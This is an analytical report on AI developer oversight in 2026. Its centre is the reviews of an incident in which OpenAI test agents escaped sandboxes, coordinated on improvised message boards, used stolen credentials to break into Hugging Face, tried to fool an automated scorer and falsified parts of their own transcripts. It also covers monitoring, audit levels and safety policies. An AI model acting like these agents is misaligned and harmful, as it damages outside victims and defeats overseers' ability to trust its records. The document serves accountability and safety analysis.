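In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development. People still supervised the work. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

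There is a practical case for having Claude rate how much of the team's work it led. A large AI company produces far more code, experiments and messages than people could read, and a model can apply one set of instructions to all of it. A manager's estimate would probably be worse. But this makes Claude both worker and reviewer. If Claude misunderstands who came up with an idea while doing the work, another copy of Claude may make the same mistake when rating it.

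The February figure limits how large such errors could have been. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with leading a fixed 10% of the tasks that people led, the index could hardly have been below 10% in any month. It was under 1% in February, so the error rate was also under about 1% then. If the error rate stayed that low, Claude really led at least 25% of the work in August, and random mistakes by the rater cannot explain the increase.

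This reasoning fails if the rater became more generous between the two months. That could have happened if Anthropic moved to a newer model or if the work became harder to classify. When people write the plan and Claude writes a few functions, Claude clearly didn't lead. When a person types two sentences and Claude proposes an experiment, runs it and drafts the conclusions, who led depends on how much those two sentences contained. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with 15% of the human-led tasks in August, the true share of Claude-led tasks would be about 13%, half of what Anthropic reported.

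A fairly cheap experiment could settle this. Someone outside the team would draw a random sample of tasks from both months, remove the dates, and have experienced researchers rate the tasks without seeing Claude's answers. A second model from another company could rate the same sample. The comparison would be less useful if the index team picked the tasks, because it would probably choose ones with tidy records. The reviewers would also need to read the original exchanges, since a summary written by Claude would contain the judgement they were meant to check.

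The direction of any bias is hard to guess. A high figure makes Claude look more capable to customers and investors, but it also suggests that the company is approaching one of its danger thresholds. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. The index does not measure either condition directly, and Claude could lead a quarter of the work without meeting either, for example if that quarter consisted mostly of routine experiments.

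In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic notes that once AI can automate research, it may also do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments. Anthropic therefore recommends "very high evidentiary standards" at that stage, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. By that standard, a human should check an index that models produce before it influences any decision about those models. There is no sign that Claude inflated these ratings on purpose, but a company that wants to detect such behaviour later should practise while the stakes are lower.

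### Whether a review can stop a release

Internal findings led OpenAI to stop some work in 2026. In August the company announced that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training intended for deployment and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both decisions followed the discovery that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In September a model in training got past a network restriction, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

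OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of its flagship model, is the best evidence that a test can prevent a release. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, in a story Reuters relayed, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model publicly in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later discussed the decision in its November post. Giving up a major product launch is expensive, so the decision is more convincing than a sentence in a policy. It also suggests that the testers could get bad news to people who could act on it, which did not happen at Boeing.

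But the decision does not show that the review could bind OpenAI's leadership, which was free to ignore the tests under the 2025 framework. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another incident would have been especially damaging, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to be cautious too. A harder test would be a case in which the Safety Advisory Group objected to a release, leadership wanted to go ahead, and the board's committee had to choose between them.

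Outsiders would have trouble identifying a launch that went ahead over an objection, because it looks like any other launch. OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations on a model, so an override should be documented inside the company. OpenAI could also publish a yearly count of the group's recommendations and how many leadership rejected, without revealing technical secrets. A count of zero rejections would still be ambiguous, since a group that knows what leadership wants may avoid recommending anything else. OpenAI already tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

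At Anthropic, the argument is about whether the company should have promised to stop at all. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other companies did. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with a narrower promise. If Anthropic clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

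Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but the new rule lets executives accept a reviewer's finding that the risk is unacceptable and still go ahead because of what competitors are doing. Under the old rule, that finding gave the company a reason to stop. Executives now need approval from the board and the trust to go ahead, which is a real constraint if those bodies are willing to refuse.

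GovAI on balance prefers honesty about these limits to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. The two organizations disagree mainly about whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise if that had required a great sacrifice, and there is no way to know, because Anthropic never faced that choice. OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection. To use it, OpenAI must say so publicly, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than that competitor.

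### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index compares these arrangements across nine companies. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company on six subjects against an absolute standard, so even the best company could get low grades. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

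| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |

The institute's first recommendation for OpenAI is to "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". It also wants OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before many employees have access to it. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and have an independent audit, and that Anthropic replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones. The institute finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

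Removing leadership's power to override OpenAI's advisory group would strengthen the group only if leadership also stopped appointing its members. If the group had a veto, executives would have a stronger reason to fill it with people who agree with them. Having the board's Safety and Security Committee appoint the members would probably do more for the group's independence, and OpenAI could still act quickly when the group makes a mistake.

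The index's governance grades partly measure disclosure, because its reviewers mostly read what companies had published or told the institute. A company that describes its process well may therefore score better than one with a good process but poor documents. Two indicators also concern the institute's own projects: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The reviewers could choose how to weight the indicators, and readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

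Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered the survey, so they had a chance to correct the record before the grading. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies already contain defences against the two main criticisms. OpenAI reserves the final decision for its leadership so that an advisory group cannot block the company by failing to act, and Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Neither defence is a reason to keep outsiders from seeing more of the evidence. OpenAI could publish the advisory group's recommendations, and Anthropic could open its logs to reviewers, without giving either group a veto.

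## Reviews of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Hugging Face detected the attack, shut the agents out and announced the breach before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Both companies therefore have their own records of what the agents did, whereas only OpenAI has records of most of its safety tests.

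The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have cut it off from the internet and the other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

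### Who noticed the attack

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own monitoring caught the intrusion. By then, the company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement, but it did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an alarm went off on 19 July because agents were attacking OpenAI's own servers. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's online account. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after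 the breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the same discovery from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August.

The two companies kept their records separately, so the match between those records is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. OpenAI also admitted this quickly, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

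However, that first public statement was misleading about who had noticed what. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would probably conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. In its August report, OpenAI explains that the alarm came six days after that breach ended, from activity against its own infrastructure that had played no part in the breach.

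OpenAI might well have found the breach even if Hugging Face had missed it, because OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials and contacted the company that had issued them. But they were looking only because the agents had later attacked OpenAI too.

### The warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began using an internal server as a message board to leave one another notes. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

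On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run, and OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server knocked it offline. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July.

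OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or how much it mattered, when they dealt with the compromised server. OpenAI's responders had identified the board a week earlier, but the information seems not to have reached the people who could act on it, as with the concerns about MCAS at Boeing.

OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The outside investigators had no authority to examine this, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why the tests continued in June and restarted in July.

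### Three accounts of the same attack

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a joint 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. Hugging Face also published a technical timeline, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

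| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the work | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI, whose lawyers also retained the security firm CrowdStrike | OpenAI asked for it and paid no fee, but gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Evidence | About 17,600 actions, recovered from logs in a sandbox the agents had used | OpenAI's logs, training records and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
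| Who selected it | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI, at first by its own criteria and later by a simpler search like one the investigators had proposed |
| Time | Three days from the end of the attack to the first disclosure | About five weeks | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Control over publication | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work |
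| Main gaps | The agents' reasoning | OpenAI's handling of the early warnings, which it is still reviewing | OpenAI's safeguards, response and repairs, the extent of the damage, and the origins of the behaviour in training |

CrowdStrike's position was similar to that of the technical consultants who worked under Covington for Microsoft. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but it does not say which findings they checked, so readers cannot give any particular finding more weight because of the advisers' review.

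METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget could do little except look for a way to cheat.

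But the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI examined itself. It found that cheating, probing of forbidden systems and serious unauthorised communication between agents had all increased during training that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. These findings are believable because they go against OpenAI's interests, but they could be incomplete, since nobody outside the company chose which training runs to examine or which part of a run to show in a chart.

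The agreement also stopped METR and Redwood from judging whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The attack may have been rare, but several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Together with the increase during training, this suggests that many of the factors behind the attack were common.

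### How the investigators got most of the transcripts

METR and Redwood planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for broader data. A transcript records an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons through a task. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face.

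The investigators then tested whether the selection was complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and trying to find the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

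A set of this size could easily leave out something that only a few agents did. A random 30% of all the transcripts would have had a 30% chance of including an act by a single agent and, if three agents had done the same thing, a 66% chance of including at least one of them. OpenAI did not choose the transcripts at random, so its set was probably more likely than a random one to include steps in the intrusion and less likely to include anything OpenAI had not thought to search for.

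On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead because it thought assembling the data would take too long. After a second visit and a second draft that still described the transcripts as incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It found them with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked all but one of the rest to an agent. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

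The extra transcripts changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the researchers had published after the second visit, OpenAI could have truthfully said that independent investigators had found no successful tampering.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back twice at a busy time, even though this would likely make the report more detailed and more embarrassing. But each invitation was OpenAI's choice. The investigators could not search its systems themselves, and if OpenAI had refused more data, they could only have reported the refusal or the gap.

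### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI said in July, and again in August, that the models had gone to Hugging Face for ExploitGym solutions. Hugging Face's timeline likewise describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

METR and Redwood have the better evidence about the agents' main motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, so most of them had little reason to steal answers. They didn't submit the answers they had generated because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting those answers.

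The accounts are partly compatible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the joint report, lists finding solutions to specific tasks among the agents' other reasons. OpenAI also reports that agents downloaded private files for a similar test from Hugging Face. An agent could have wanted such files for their answers or for clues about scoring.

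Hugging Face could see what the agents did but had to infer why. Its agreement with OpenAI's explanation also adds little support for that explanation, because OpenAI was contributing to Hugging Face's account of the incident and the two may have relied on the same information. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning from when the agents decided to join. Models do not always write down their motives, but written reasoning from hundreds of agents is better evidence of motive than a list of commands.

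If the agents were only trying to get answers, OpenAI could keep the answers somewhere safer, but if they were trying to make cheating look honest, OpenAI also has to protect the records it uses to judge its models.

### Whether the agents altered OpenAI's records

The two August reports appear to contradict each other about the reliability of those records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

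Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI may also have meant only attempts to change earlier entries, and the investigators found no successful attempts of that kind. But if the monitors read the same transcripts, OpenAI's statement is wrong. METR and Redwood could not settle this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims. OpenAI had received their findings on 19 August, a week before both reports came out, and could have explained the difference.

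The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, and both reports describe little evidence that they tried to deceive people. This is reassuring about the attack itself, but it leaves a concern for future reviews, because an agent that can falsify a test entry might also be able to falsify an important one.

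Reviewers usually prefer records made at the time, assuming that nobody under review has altered them. When an AI agent under review has access to its own records, the reviewer needs a copy that the agent could never have reached.

### What the investigators could not establish

METR and Redwood are unusually open about the limits of their work. They looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but acknowledge that a skillful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. They also could not rule out that agents had edited the message board, because agents had regained administrator access to its server by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think material changes were unlikely, because the agents had little reason to make them and the attempts shown in the transcripts failed.

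The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Because those agents never finished, nobody knows whether their plan to fool the scorer would have worked. The investigators also could not run new experiments on the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it.

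The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word for several other points. OpenAI told them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. It also told them that they were not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, though they saw only one transcript from that period. OpenAI's own report describes a great deal of activity in those days, when agents controlled the old server and shared credentials and results. This activity may not have been critical to how the agents got into Hugging Face, since OpenAI rebuilt the server before the attack. But it could help to explain why they behaved as they did, because OpenAI also says that the model behind the new message board had been in training while an earlier board existed. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, which an investigator with a wider mandate could examine.

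The investigators also had to rely on one of the models under investigation. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, too much for three people to read in six days, so they had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on Sol. Wijk and colleagues say that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised the change with an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

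Hugging Face avoided this problem partly by accident. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests to analyse the attack logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. METR and Redwood could have used a similar model to recheck a sample of Sol's work, and OpenAI could have kept the transcripts private by running that model on its own hardware. A second model would also make mistakes, but it would be less likely to make the same ones as Sol.

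### OpenAI's control over the joint report

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the joint report and did so in several places. The investigators' private version contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the main model.

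METR and Redwood had a useful safeguard against misleading cuts. OpenAI had agreed that they could publish the terms of the work, and they stated at the front of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text says so. By contrast, readers of Jones's open report on MI5 learned what it had left out only from the High Court.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, although the investigators stand by their conclusions. METR's policy of refusing payment therefore removes only part of the pressure on them.

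In a LessWrong forum comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US government's accident investigator, has after a plane crash. The criticism of the mandate and the redactions is fair, but the final terms gave the investigators much better access to transcripts than the original ones. They used that access to establish facts that OpenAI's public statements had omitted or described differently.

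### The other outside systems

The agents also used systems belonging to other companies and their customers. In a 28 July update, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. They only read data in two of the four. The table covers the cases for which OpenAI or the investigators have given more detail.

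| Outside system | Date of the event | Who detected it | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI told the victim | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face user accounts, entered by agents in training | 13 and 26 May | Unknown, though an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August |
| A customer's system hosted by Modal, a cloud company | From 9 July | Hugging Face, which contacted Modal on 13 July | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently 28 July, without a name |
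| A user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | 9–13 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI, in separate investigations | By 20 July | Unknown | Apparently 28 July, without a name |
| Hugging Face's internal servers | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |

A full set of dates is public for only one victim, Hugging Face, which had announced the breach itself. OpenAI said in July that it was notifying the owners of the other services directly, but it did not give dates. The owner of a small account may have no security team to notice an intruder, and might never learn of the intrusion unless OpenAI finds and reports it.

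### Searching old logs

After the attack, OpenAI used AI models to search the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and test runs for signs of misbehaviour. It discovered that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training. A company can find a lot this way, because an AI agent leaves a far more complete record than a human employee does, and the search does not depend on anyone confessing.

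Someone has to decide what to look for, and a search for known kinds of misconduct provides little evidence about unknown kinds. OpenAI says that hindsight improved its searches for this type of behaviour, which implies that earlier searches would have missed some of it. METR and Redwood had the same difficulty. Their first search for deception did not find the falsified transcripts, and the later search designed to find falsification still missed a case by the agent that had started the message board.

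The record can also be incomplete. Some agents' sandboxes reset during the tests and erased part of their transcripts, so the investigators lost an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents had found the board. OpenAI's logs mainly show what its agents sent and received. To learn what an intruder changed or copied on someone else's system, OpenAI also needs the victim's records, and it could confirm the link to Hugging Face only by comparing information with the company.

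On 28 July OpenAI said it had not identified any other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack "based on our review to date". The qualification was appropriate because the search was still going on and OpenAI had already found intrusions into other accounts that nobody had reported publicly.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, and METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. Until companies do this, one that searches its logs thoroughly will report more incidents than one that barely looks, so the public could mistake the careless company for the safer one.

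OpenAI also used the old records to test its new monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the test used an attack that OpenAI already understood. An outsider could run a fairer test by planting new kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary transcripts, without telling the monitoring team what to expect, and counting how many the system catches.

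An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI received alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but it let the first test continue and restarted its cyber tests two days after the second alarm. Under its new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. An outside reviewer could check whether they do by comparing when alerts arrived with when runs stopped.

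## Proposed audit standards and new laws for AI developers

METR and Redwood saw OpenAI's transcripts in the summer of 2026 because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI had to agree to the questions they investigated. Several proposals would replace such invitations with regular audits on standard terms, and a new Illinois law will require such audits. The proposals and the law differ most in how many of a developer's statements the auditor would have to accept without checking.

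### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent organisations use AI developers' confidential information to verify their safety and security claims. They want auditors to assess whole companies, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead readers about its developer. For example, a developer might protect its main product well but let staff use a riskier model internally. It might also loosen a safety filter the week after an audit ends.

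The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at each level also get the access listed for the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Scope | Access | What auditors still take on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system and the decisions about it | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; written statements about the company | Most of what the company says about itself | Possible already |
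| AAL-2 | Months, at least | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Some of the models' internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything the company does | All models in full; internal messages about safety; any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
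| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including possible attempts to cheat | Tamper-evident records; hardware; facilities, at short notice | That nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests, which might show, for example, that a model can write working attack code, but they rely on the company's written statements for most other matters. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such a review would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

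Independence of evidence improves most at AAL-2, where auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the model on sale is the one they examined, and compare the written release procedure with records of what staff did. They would probably notice if a team had reported only its favourable test results, but they could still miss a hidden training run, because audits at the two lower levels, including AAL-2, are better at finding mistakes than fraud.

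The authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all advanced general-purpose AI because it matches the best current practice, so developers could adopt it immediately. They argue that developers of the most capable models should aim to reach AAL-2 soon, since it relies less on the company's own claims and covers more of the company. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now.

The recommendation of AAL-2 reflects what auditors can do more than what the risks might justify. The paper describes higher levels as suited to cases where errors would be severe or companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Both conditions arguably apply to the leading developers, so by the paper's reasoning AAL-2 may be too low for them.

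It is hard to say how close AAL-2 is in practice. METR and Redwood's investigation had some elements of it, including logs and conversations with staff, but covered a single incident in six days on site. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for their investigation, so audits that need AI to read the records could cost considerably more.

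Several authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work from an auditing requirement. This is some reason to be cautious about their case for more audits, but much less reason to doubt their account of what each level can miss.

### One claim at each level

Outsiders can see very little of how developers use their own models, so a claim about internal use is a good test of the four levels. Suppose a developer states that it uses a certain model internally only within its approved scope. Under that scope, researchers may use the model to write code but may not leave it running unattended on the servers that train its successor.

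At AAL-1, the auditor could read the approval and ask managers whether staff follow it. Tests on the model would show what it could do on those servers but not whether anyone had put it there, so the auditor would have to repeat the developer's attestation in the report.

At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the approval with a sample of server logs, interview researchers and read reports of past incidents. If 5 of 1,000 internal projects broke the rule and the auditor checked 100 at random, the chance of checking at least one of the five would be about 41%. If the developer left a project off its list, the auditor would probably learn of it only if an interviewee mentioned it.

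At AAL-3, the auditor would have the detailed logs and could compare them with the developer's total use of computing power. If the developer's chips had done far more work than the listed projects needed, the auditor would ask what else had been running. This would expose a large hidden project, but a small one could fit within the margin of error, and someone who had compromised the monitoring system could hide more.

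At AAL-4, the hardware would supply cryptographic evidence of what it had run, and separate teams of auditors would make unannounced inspections. In the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. These measures would help with that problem, as long as the agents could not also alter the hardware's records.

Even an AAL-4 auditor would need a precise definition of the approved scope. Hardware records might show that the model ran on a training server at 3 a.m., but not whether a researcher was supervising it. If the approval only required staff to use the model responsibly, even full access would not let the auditor determine whether they had complied.

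### Internal audit at an AI developer

Permanent internal auditors could examine this kind of evidence every day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how a developer could set up such a team as the third line in the three lines model. The chief audit executive would report to the board, which would approve the audit plan. This would give directors a source of information besides the executives whose decisions they may need to reverse.

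The authors compare three possible subjects for an audit:

- **The model.** Auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether safeguards work. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly.
- **The systems around the model.** Auditors check access restrictions, logging, security and the response to incidents. Ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills, and these controls change more slowly than models do.
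- **Governance.** Auditors check who can approve, delay or override a release. This costs the least and stays valid the longest.

Auditors would mainly need to examine the systems to check the claim about internal use, because access controls and logs can show who ran the model and where. The same kind of audit might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when word of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. An auditor with no expertise in AI could have found that weakness by testing how incident reports move through the company.

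A developer could employ all its internal auditors directly, outsource the work, or have an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement because it lets the company limit who sees the most sensitive material and still gives the audits some outside credibility. Full outsourcing would raise fewer doubts about independence but expose more secrets.

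They also sort the information an auditor might need into four types. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, procedural information includes internal reports and system documentation, and operational information includes interviews and incident records. Technical information, such as logs, code and test results, allows the best audits but does the most damage if it leaks. A company could grant access in tiers, set time limits on it, or have auditors work in a "clean room", an isolated environment for handling confidential material.

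Annual audits would probably be too infrequent for some subjects. If a developer released a major model every 110 days, a rate the authors cite for the field, it would release about three between audits. They therefore suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals.

The paper is based on professional auditing standards, theories of risk-based auditing and earlier writing about AI governance. Its ratings of cost and disruption as low, medium or high are informed judgements, and developers would have to try the arrangements to find out whether the ratings are right.

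Brundage and colleagues think that internal auditors are too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by themselves. This objection is strong if the aim is to reassure the public, which would not normally see the auditors' reports. It is weaker if the aim is to inform the board, as long as the board protects the chief audit executive from dismissal by management, as the law protected the CIA's Inspector General from the Director.

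### What the new laws require

Most existing rules leave developers to assess themselves. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

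A developer's statement therefore remains a self-attestation under both state laws, although making a false one is riskier in California. The Governor of California (2025) announced that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who reveal significant risks and lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties. These protections make it safer for an employee to contradict a published claim they know is wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no whistleblower provisions in the New York law.

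The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Brundage and colleagues report that signatories must undergo independent outside evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. These evaluations can replace some of a developer's claims about how its model behaves. For claims about risk management, Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing it and report the results to the board, but can decide who does the work. Companies that follow the code are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

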